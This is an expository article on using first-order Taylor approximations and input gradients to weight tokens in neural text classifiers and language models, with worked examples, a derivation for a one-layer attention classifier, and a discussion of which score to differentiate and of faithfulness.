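# First-order Taylor approximation of a neural text classifier's score as a source of token weights

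## Text classifiers, embeddings and the search for the words that mattered

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, label a film review as positive or negative, or identify which of a hundred languages a document is in. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn a very large set of numbers from labelled examples. These networks output a label and a probability but no reasons, and people who rely on the label often want to know which words produced it.

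A first-order Taylor approximation offers one way to estimate which words mattered to a neural text classifier, and it takes little computation. Near any single input, a smooth function is almost linear, and the weights of a linear function are easy to read. So one can approximate the network's score near the text in question with a linear function, take that function's weights, and condense them into one number per word.

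### From a sentence to a score

A text classifier first divides a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, and rare ones are split. The sentence "I hate the movie" becomes four tokens. Each token has a position in a fixed vocabulary, which determines its row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list) of real numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Training usually adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. If each embedding has 60 entries, the network's only input for this sentence is 240 real numbers.

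Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the result. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. Architectures vary widely in how they connect their layers, but a classifier of any design ends with one number for each class, called the class score or logit.

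Class scores can be any real numbers, so a last step converts them into probabilities. With several classes, that step is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives an example with six scores: 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. The softmax assigns the fifth class a probability of 0.74. With two classes, a single score $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability.

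For explanations, it usually makes sense to use the score before this last step. The softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "positive" can rise just because the score for "negative" fell. The sigmoid also flattens out towards 0 and 1. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of one half and just under 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, so when the probability is near 0 or 1, a change in the score barely affects it.

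### A classifier that explains itself, and one that does not

Some classifiers need no explanation method. O'Connor (2024), in the lecture slides *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, describes the simplest of these, the linear bag-of-words model. It ignores word order and counts how often each word occurs. Every word has one weight per class. For each class, the model multiplies each word's weight by its count and adds up the products, then picks the class with the highest total. If "hate" has a weight of −3 for the positive class and occurs twice, its entire contribution to that class's score is −6.

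The same holds for any linear model, whatever its features. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, score a short film review on six features, with these values and weights:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a positive list | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words from a negative list | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
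| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The products and a bias of 0.1 add up to 0.83, which the sigmoid turns into a 70% probability that the review is positive. The length term in the last row is a little odd, because setting it to zero would drop the score to −2.1 and make the review negative. A person asked to justify the positive label would point to "great" and "enjoyable" and would hardly think of the number of words.

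A bag of words discards context. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have identical word counts, so they get identical scores. A designer can add a feature for each pair of neighbouring words, but has to choose the useful combinations or generate them in bulk. A neural network learns combinations by itself, but it no longer has a single weight for each word.

Even when every weight in a network is known, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A small example is XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single linear unit can compute it. Jurafsky and Martin show a solution with three ReLU units. Two hidden units compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and the output unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-2h_2)$. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output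 from 0 to 1 if $x_2$ is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if $x_2$ is 1. Similarly, the effect of the word "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and a real network contains an enormous number of such dependencies.

### Asking about one input at a time

The way around this is to ask how the score would respond if the numbers representing this particular text changed slightly, rather than what a word counts for in general. The partial derivative of the score with respect to one input entry is the rate at which the score changes when that entry changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The gradient is the vector of all these partial derivatives, here one for each entry of each token's embedding.

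A score's gradient can change in size and sign from one input to another, as the toy score $S = (2u+v)^2$ shows. At $u=1$ and $v=1$, the score is 9 and its partial derivative with respect to $u$ is 12. Raising $u$ to 1.01 should therefore add about 0.12, and the true increase is 0.1204. At $u=-1$ and $v=1$, the derivative with respect to $u$ is −4, so a small increase in $u$ lowers the score. At $u=v=0$, the derivative is zero.

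In a real network, backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output backwards. In the toy case, where the inner sum is $h = 2u+v$, the score at $u=v=1$ changes 6 times as fast as $h$, and $h$ changes twice as fast as $u$, so the score changes 12 times as fast as $u$. In a deep network, backpropagation repeats this multiplication layer by layer and reuses the intermediate results, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all 240 entries of "I hate the movie". Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but an explanation keeps the weights fixed and uses only the derivatives at the input.

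### From molecules to words

Researchers used such derivatives to explain individual decisions before applying them to text. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues noted that existing methods could rank features for a whole dataset, but only decision trees explained individual decisions. They proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability as the explanation. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly.

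Their most substantial test came from drug discovery. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, much as a bag of words describes a text. On 4,512 further compounds, the gradients were positive for nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful, and negative for all five known to be protective. A global ranking of substructures might have shown the same pattern. But one harmful substructure, the epoxide, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it, and toxicologists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't have this harmful effect in steroids. An average over the dataset would have hidden this exception because it applies to only a subset of the compounds.

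Baehrens and colleagues also noted that the gradient can fail in the middle of a cluster of similar examples. The class probability may be at its maximum there, which makes the gradient zero even though a large enough step would change the class. They suggested using second derivatives in that case, which recover the relevant direction but not its sign, and conceded that even these give no information where the probability is completely flat.

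Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and justified it by Taylor expansion. They began with a linear score, where the magnitude of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, so they approximated it by a linear function near the given image and used that function's weights. They differentiated the unnormalised class score rather than the softmax probability. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, which they reduced to one number by taking the largest absolute value.

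Their evidence was indirect. The network had learned only from labels for whole images, yet its derivatives, combined with a colour-segmentation step, located objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest with 46.4% error. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object positions, had 29.9% error. The derivatives therefore held real information about where the object was, but they did not outline it precisely.

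Words are discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give this as the reason why methods from computer vision do not carry over directly to text. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, nevertheless applied the method to a network that builds sentence vectors from word embeddings and a document vector from the sentence vectors. They differentiated the training loss instead of the class score, and computed that loss with the opposite of the network's own prediction as the correct label.

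Later that year, a second paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), explained how to get from embeddings back to words. A word can be written as a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the word's embedding. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient at that embedding, so each word gets a single number. The same calculation at the sentence level gives one number per sentence.

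The sentence scores were tested on 25,000 IMDB film reviews. A separate, simpler classifier, trained on complete reviews, labelled 83.04% of the full test reviews correctly. Given only the highest-scoring sentences, at most a fifth of each review, it still labelled 82.84% correctly, against 73.20% for sentences drawn at random. This is good evidence that the method finds sentences that express an opinion, but much weaker evidence that it finds the ones the network used, because the test measured a different classifier's accuracy.

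In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the derivative of the class score with respect to every dimension of each word's embedding. They displayed the absolute values as a heatmap with one row per word, because the basic unit in language is a whole vector, whereas in an image it is a single pixel. They applied the method to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They cautioned that first derivatives only roughly approximate a word's contribution and may not cope with highly non-linear cases. One of their networks classified a sentence correctly based on a clause to which the derivatives gave almost no weight.

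### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap with "hate" in the darkest colour calls for some caution because it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In the six-feature film review, an account that highlights "great" and "enjoyable" is plausible, but a faithful one has to include the length of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020)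 goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good does not test its faithfulness, since people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with it does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and would do better at their task, even though no heatmap had anything to do with the model's reasoning. Comparing explanations with the correct labels also fails as a test, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well.

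Heatmaps also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but don't endorse. The XOR network violates it with only two inputs. Because every explanation simplifies the model, a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

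*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness precisely enough to apply the definition to gradients. Relevance scores are faithful only relative to a stated family of changes to the input. They must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have encountered inputs changed in this way during training. The paper concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while the changes people have in mind are larger. That seems right for most questions about words, but it depends on the chosen family. If the family contains only small enough changes to the embeddings, the gradient of a smooth score can predict their effects to any desired accuracy. Deleting "hate" or replacing it with "love" is a much larger change, and the gradient's prediction is only as good as the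 score is close to linear between the original and changed embeddings.

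## The first-order expansion of the score

All the embedding entries of a text, such as the 240 for "I hate the movie", form one long vector $e$. A trained network is then a function $S$ that maps $e$ to the class score. If $e_0$ is the vector of the text to explain and $d$ is a change to it, the expansion estimates the score of the changed input, $S(e_0+d)$, from the score and its gradient at $e_0$, both of which take little computation.

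### From the gradient to a linear model

One-variable calculus is enough for the derivation. Move in a straight line from $e_0$ towards $e_0+d$, and let $g(t)=S(e_0+td)$ be the score after a fraction $t$ of the way. By the chain rule, the slope at the start is

$$g'(0)=\sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_j}\,d_j = w\cdot d,$$

where $w$ is the gradient of $S$ at $e_0$. If that slope stayed the same all the way, the score would change by exactly $w\cdot d$. Usually it doesn't, so the equation needs a correction $r(d)$, the remainder:

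$$S(e_0+d)=S(e_0)+w\cdot d+r(d).$$

So far this is true by definition, since $r(d)$ is whatever the other terms miss. By Taylor's theorem, if $S$ is differentiable at $e_0$, the remainder also shrinks faster than the change does. For the toy score $(2u+v)^2$ at $u=v=1$, raising $u$ by 0.02 leaves a remainder of 0.0016, and halving that step to 0.01 cuts the remainder to a quarter, 0.0004.

Dropping the remainder gives the first-order Taylor approximation. Substituting $d=e-e_0$ brings it into the familiar form of a linear model:

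$$S(e)\approx S(e_0)+w\cdot(e-e_0)=w\cdot e+b,\qquad b=S(e_0)-w\cdot e_0.$$

This is the tangent model. Its graph is a plane that touches the graph of the score at $e_0$ and has the same slope there in every direction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that most explanation methods rely on the simplicity of linear models at some point, but of the methods it reviews, only the input gradient linearises the whole network with respect to its input. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages gradients along a path from a baseline (a vector that stands for absent input) to the real input. It expresses the difference between the scores at these two points as a sum of contributions, which is linear in the contributions but not in $e$.

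The tangent model has weights and a bias like an ordinary linear classifier, but both $w$ and $b$ depend on $e_0$, so each text has its own tangent plane. Li and colleagues write the weights as $w(e)$ to show this dependence. A weight computed for "hate" in one review therefore can't be reused in another.

The constant $b$ makes the tangent plane match the true score at the expansion point. It is unrelated to the biases inside the network. It equals the tangent model's prediction for an input whose embeddings are all zero, but such an input is usually far from any real text, and the true score there may be quite different.

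Besides interpreting the weights as "importance", Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as identifying an input entry where a small change moves the score a lot. For text, that entry is one coordinate of an embedding.

### "Not good", worked in full

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads two-word texts and uses embeddings with two entries. The embedding of "not" is $(0,1)$ and that of "good" is $(2,0)$. Let $a$ be the first entry of the second word, which measures how positive the word is, and let $n$ be the second entry of the first word, which measures negation. The classifier computes

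$$S=a(1-2n),$$

and calls the text positive if $S$ is above zero. For "not good", $a=2$ and $n=1$, so $S=2\times(1-2)=-2$.

The score depends on only two of the four embedding entries. Their derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}=1-2n=-1,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial n}=-2a=-4.$$

The other two derivatives are zero. So the gradient at "not" is $(0,-4)$ and the gradient at "good" is $(-1,0)$. To get $b$, multiply each derivative by the entry it belongs to and add up: $w\cdot e_0=(-4)(1)+(-1)(2)=-6$. Then $b=-2-(-6)=4$, and the tangent model is

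$$S\approx 4-a-4n.$$

At $a=2$ and $n=1$ it returns −2, as it must.

"Good" gets a negative weight, which looks like a mistake. It isn't one. The factor $1-2n$ multiplies $a$, and with "not" in front that factor is −1, so a more strongly positive second word would push this classifier's score further down. Raising $a$ from 2 to 2.5 changes the score from −2 to −2.5. The weight describes how the score responds to "good" in this text. It would be wrong to conclude that the classifier has learned to treat "good" as a negative word in general, and replacing "not" with a neutral word shows why. Let "so" have the embedding $(0,0)$:

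| | "not good" | "so good" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient at the first word | (0, −4) | (0, −4) |
| Gradient at "good" | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $b$ | 4 | 0 |

The network and the embedding of "good" are the same in both columns, but the weight on "good" changes sign and $b$ also changes. A trained network handles negation less regularly than this toy model. Li and colleagues found that their network did not apply one fixed transformation for "not", and that its representation of "not bad" was closer to the negative words than to the positive ones.

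In this example, the remainder is zero if only $a$ or only $n$ changes, because the score is linear in each of them separately. If $a$ rises to 2.1 while $n$ falls to 0.9, the true score is −1.68 and the tangent model predicts −1.70. The difference of 0.02 comes from the product of the two changes. The difference can be large when the changes are large. With all embeddings at zero, the tangent model predicts 4, while the true score is 0.

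### The shape of the gradient and the cost of computing it

The gradient has one entry for every entry of $e$, so it can be written as a table with a row for each token and a column for each embedding dimension. In the toy example the table is 2 by 2, and for "I hate the movie" it is 4 by 60. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 dimensions each has about four million derivatives, so users condense each row into a single token weight.

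Backpropagation fills this table in two passes through the network:

1. The forward pass looks up the embeddings, runs them through the layers and stores the intermediate results. It ends with the logits.
2. The user picks one number as the score. Its derivative with respect to itself is 1, and the backward pass starts from there.
3. The backward pass applies the chain rule to one operation after another, in reverse order. Where an intermediate result fed into several later operations, it adds up what comes back from each.
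4. It stops at the embeddings. The step before them is a lookup by vocabulary number, and a lookup has no derivative.

For "not good", the forward pass computes $m=1-2n=-1$ and then $S=am=-2$. The backward pass gives the derivative of $S$ as $m=-1$ with respect to $a$ and $a=2$ with respect to $m$. The derivative of $m$ with respect to $n$ is $-2$, so the derivative of $S$ with respect to $n$ is $2\times(-2)=-4$.

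The number of operations needed to compute the gradient backward hardly depends on the number of inputs. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient this way takes less than six times as many operations as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as many. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple that is often about 4 to 5. Differentiating in the forward direction would instead multiply the number of operations by the number of inputs, which is in the millions for the long prompt. The backward method is faster but uses more memory because it has to keep the intermediate results, and in the worst case the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

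Explanations take less computation than these figures suggest, because they don't need derivatives for the network's own weights. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, switched those derivatives off and timed one example on a language model. In that single timing, on one graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069. By contrast, erasing each token in turn and measuring the change directly requires a separate run of the model for every token, as Yin and Neubig (2022) note in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*.

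One backward pass gives the derivatives of only one score. Getting the derivatives of a model's entire final hidden vector takes one pass per entry, usually thousands, so the user has to choose a single number to differentiate.

### An exact gradient for a small attention classifier

The gradient of a large network is available only as the output of this procedure, but if the network is small enough, we can write the gradient as a formula and see what it consists of. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives this formula for a classifier with a single attention layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different tokens.

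Their classifier has several attention heads that work in parallel, and its score is the average of the heads' outputs. Within a head, each token's embedding $e_t$, which also encodes the token's position, yields two vectors: a key $k_t=W_ke_t$ and a value $v_t=W_ve_t$. A special classification token supplies a third vector, the query $q$. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the token gets:

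$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_{att}})}{\sum_s\exp(q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{att}})},$$

where $d_{att}$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is $f=W_\ell\sum_t\alpha_tv_t$, a linear function of the attention-weighted average of the values.

Changing $e_t$ changes both the token's value and its attention, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms. For one head, their Theorem 4.1 reads

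$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_{att}}}\;W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_sv_s\Big)\,W_k^\top q,$$

and with several heads the gradient is the average of these expressions.

Freezing the attention weights gives the value term, on the left of the plus sign. The head is then a linear model whose weights are the same for every token except for the factor $\alpha_t$.

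The attention term is easier to read after a small rewriting. Let $u_t=W_\ell v_t$, which is the output the head would give if all its attention went to token $t$. The actual output is then the weighted average $f=\sum_s\alpha_su_s$, and the attention term becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_t(u_t-f)}{\sqrt{d_{att}}}\,W_k^\top q.$$

Moving a token's embedding along $W_k^\top q$ makes it match the query better and attract more attention. Extra attention raises the output if the token's $u_t$ is above the current average $f$ and lowers it if $u_t$ is below. If two tokens have attention 0.2 and 0.8, and $u$ equal to 5 and 0, the output is 1 and the factors $\alpha_t(u_t-f)$ are 0.8 and −0.8. The token with $u=0$ adds nothing to the output, but its attention term is still negative because any further attention it draws reduces the attention on the other token. These factors always sum to zero over the text,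 since the total attention is fixed.

The theorem bears on a long-standing dispute among researchers over whether attention weights are themselves an explanation. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate. But attention weights are never negative, and they leave out $W_\ell$, the part of the network that determines how the attended information affects the score. When a token's value is close to the average, only $\alpha_tW_v^\top W_\ell^\top$ remains, and its entries can be negative however much attention the token gets.

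Lopardo and colleagues also derived the weights that LIME would give for the same classifier. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For long texts, its weight for a token depends mainly on $\alpha_tu_t$ minus the corresponding quantity for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. Multiplying the gradient's value term by the embedding also gives $\alpha_tu_t$, so the two methods share this term. LIME's approximate weights have no counterpart to the gradient's attention term.

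It is hard to tell how much of this applies to a real transformer. The model has one layer, no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no ReLUs, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models. The derivation also holds the query fixed. In a deeper transformer, the classification token's vector already contains information from every other token by the second layer, so changing a word also changes the query, which adds terms to the gradient.

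### Which number to differentiate

A classifier with several classes produces a logit $z_c$ and a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$, and a tangent model exists for any of these numbers or any smooth function of them. The resulting weights can differ even in sign. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between them. Differentiating the softmax gives

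$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c}=p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i}=-p_cp_i\quad(i\neq c),$$

and by the chain rule

$$\nabla p_c=\sum_i\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i}\nabla z_i=p_c\Big(\nabla z_c-\sum_ip_i\nabla z_i\Big).$$

The sum on the right is the probability-weighted average of the logits' gradients. A feature therefore raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds this average (*ECSEL*, 2026). Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their logits have derivatives 1, 2 and 0 with respect to an embedding entry. The average is $0.7+0.4+0=1.1$. Increasing the entry raises the first class's logit but lowers its probability, with derivative $0.7\times(1-1.1)=-0.07$, because the second class's logit rises faster.

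Class $c$ itself takes part in that average. Separating it out gives a form that is more useful for comparing scores:

$$\nabla p_c=p_c(1-p_c)\,g_c,\qquad g_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_{s\neq c}\beta_s\nabla z_s,\qquad \beta_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_c}.$$

The weights $\beta_s$ are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. So $g_c$ contrasts the class with its rivals, and the strongest rival counts most. In the example $g_c=1-\tfrac23\times2=-\tfrac13$, and multiplying by $0.7\times0.3$ gives −0.07 again. Several of the usual scores turn out to have this same vector as their gradient, up to a factor:

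| Score | Gradient | Factor on $g_c$ at $p_c=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ | $g_c$ | 1 |
| Log-probability, $\log p_c$ | $(1-p_c)\,g_c$ | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy loss with $c$ as the label, $-\log p_c$ | $-(1-p_c)\,g_c$ | −0.01 |
| Probability, $p_c$ | $p_c(1-p_c)\,g_c$ | 0.0099 |
| Logit, $z_c$ | $\nabla z_c$ | (not a multiple of $g_c$) |
| Difference of two logits, $z_c-z_f$ | $\nabla z_c-\nabla z_f$ | (not a multiple of $g_c$, except with two classes) |

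For a given text, the gradients of the log-odds, log-probability, loss and probability differ only by a factor that is the same for every token. These scores therefore rank the tokens identically by gradient norm, though the loss reverses all signs. The logit can produce a different ranking because it leaves out the other classes.

Log-probability and probability should rank tokens identically when the gradient is taken only at the input, but their rankings can differ when a method combines gradients from several points. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ranked prompt tokens by their effect on the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens. Across 120 questions, the rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and only 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Nguyen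 used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients from many points between a zero input and the real one. The gradients of log-probability and probability differ by a factor that changes from point to point, so their sums can rank tokens differently. In an image example by Lerma and Lucas, replacing the probability by its logarithm clearly changed the result of a method that follows a path, but made almost no visible difference to methods that take one gradient at the input.

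Many two-class classifiers pass a single logit $z$ through a sigmoid to get a probability $p$. Then $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla z$, with no other logits to subtract. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every embedding entry, so each token has the same sign and rank whether its weight comes from the logit or the probability. If the toy classifier passes its score of −2 through a sigmoid, the probability of "positive" is 0.119 and the factor is 0.105. The derivatives −4 and −1 become −0.42 and −0.105, so their ratio is still four to one.

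A two-class classifier may also have two logits and a softmax. The probability's gradient is then proportional to $\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2$, so using $z_1$ alone could rank the tokens differently. The choice seems to make little difference in trained sentiment classifiers. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) explained the predicted class's logit alone and then its difference from another class's logit. The correlation between these explanations was above 0.99 on two sentiment datasets. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified backward pass that has gradient times input as a special case, so the correlation may be lower for plain gradients.

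The usual argument for differentiating the logit is that the gradients of the other scores shrink as the classifier becomes confident. *GAUGE* (2026), which presents a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, uses the logit for this reason and warns that the log-likelihood may understate the contribution of informative evidence. This concern is overstated within a single text, because a factor common to all tokens changes neither their order nor their proportions. It becomes serious when someone compares or averages weights across texts, because the texts the classifier is surest about then hardly count. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because it concerns only the class in question. They also tried the probability when generating images to maximise a class, but the images looked worse.

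Lerma and Lucas come down on the side of probabilities, with an exception for methods prone to fading gradients. Training minimises a loss that depends on the probabilities, and the gradient of the correct class's probability captures an input's entire effect on that loss, which the gradient of one logit does not. They also consider an input that raises all logits equally. It has no effect on any probability, yet its logit gradient can be as large as one likes. (For the same reason, two networks with identical predictions can have different logit gradients.)

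Evidence from images supports using a contrast when several classes are plausible. Wang and Wang proposed $g_c$ as an explanation in 2022, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated their experiments. On nine image networks, changing the pixels in the direction of the logit's gradient raised the logit, but raising the probability and the accuracy required the contrast. This result nearly follows from the definitions, so a second experiment is more informative. It used photographs of birds for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that counted in favour of the leading species. Before blurring, the leading species' share of the top two classes' probability was 0.712. Choosing the regions with a linear approximation of the logit lowered this share slightly to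 0.695, as regions that support one bird's logit often support a similar bird's logit too. Choosing them with the contrast raised it to 0.789.

The log-odds both contrast the class with its rivals and have a gradient with respect to the logits that doesn't fade. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for them in a related problem, tracing a language model's output to its training documents, on the grounds that confidence forces the cross-entropy gradient towards zero, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits keeps a minimum length. The derivatives with respect to anything earlier in the computation, such as the model's parameters or the embeddings, can still be small for other reasons.

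Papers sometimes define one score but differentiate another quantity. Li and colleagues derive their weights from the class score, but their heatmaps for "I hate the movie" show absolute derivatives of the loss. Their networks end in a softmax, so by the algebra above, these heatmaps show the size of the contrast $g_c$ rather than the size of the logit's gradient.

### When the class is the next word

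A language model is also a classifier, one that picks the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The obvious score is the logit of the token it produced. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) differentiates the raw logit of the word that actually came next in a story, or of the word's first token if the tokenizer splits it.

With so many classes, the choice of rival matters more. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Yin and Neubig explained this by gradient times input, which tends to give the most weight to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why the verb is "barking". They therefore differentiated $z_t-z_f$, the target token's logit minus that of a rival they call the foil. "Dog" stands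 out as evidence for "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking". Anything that raises all logits equally leaves this difference unchanged, and the difference equals $\log(p_t/p_f)$ because the softmax's denominator cancels.

To test this, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form, such as "teenagers" requiring "themselves" rather than "herself". The difference of logits generally gave that word more weight than the single logit did, and the advantage tended to grow with the word's distance from the prediction. The single logit did not always do better than random weights. The gain may be small in classifiers with few classes. Eberle and colleagues compared both kinds of explanation with human annotations for a task with five medical occupations, and overall agreement differed by at most 0.06.

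If an answer can take several forms, the difference can be taken between groups of tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) asks language models to rate a patient's risk, sums the probabilities of all variants of "HIGH" and, separately, of "LOW", and differentiates the logarithm of the ratio of the "HIGH" sum to the "LOW" sum. A positive weight means that a token pushes the model towards "HIGH".

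Liu and colleagues wanted a score for the whole distribution over next words, for cases like translation where several continuations are acceptable. Differentiating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a natural measure of how far the distribution has moved, gives every token a weight of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when the input is unchanged and its gradient there is zero. They instead take the model's final hidden vector, find the direction in which a small change would alter the distribution most, and differentiate the vector's component in that direction. Another of their scores uses the vector's length, which controls how sharply peaked the distribution is. Both need only one backward pass. Zeroing out the tokens that these scores ranked highest usually lowered the correct next word's log-probability somewhat more than zeroing out those ranked highest using the logit.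 On a test of long-range comprehension, the average drop rose from 1.30 to 1.32 for one model and from 1.34 to 1.55 for another, so the gain depends heavily on the model.

When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The best clues for predicting "noir" may include "Le chien est", which the model wrote, although "black" accounts for the meaning. In the experiment on 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total weight and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating these weights as a measure of the prompt's influence.

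Nguyen also held the generated words fixed, and the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. That result again depends on Integrated Gradients, where fixing some words alters the path. With a single gradient at the input, the prompt tokens have the same weights whether or not the generated words appear in the map, because a partial derivative already holds everything else fixed. Explaining a whole generated answer requires a different score, the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, with those tokens held at their actual values.

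## From weights on dimensions to one weight per token

There are several ways to reduce a token's row of the gradient table to one weight. They correspond to different questions about the classifier, and the choice can change which token gets the highest weight.

### Heatmaps with 60 numbers per word

Li and colleagues first looked at the table as it stands. They trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels for each sentence and the phrases in it. A standard recurrent network combines each new word with a running summary of the words before it. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds gates that control how much of that summary is kept, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. All three used 60 dimensions per word and told positive from negative sentences with 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8%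 accuracy, respectively.

In the heatmap for "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest values in the row for "hate". The LSTM's heatmap was more concentrated on that word than the standard network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's had almost nothing anywhere else. In the heatmap for "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the standard network gave considerable weight to words unrelated to sentiment, but "hate" still stood out although seven or eight more words followed it. This mattered at the time because gradients in recurrent networks can vanish over long distances.

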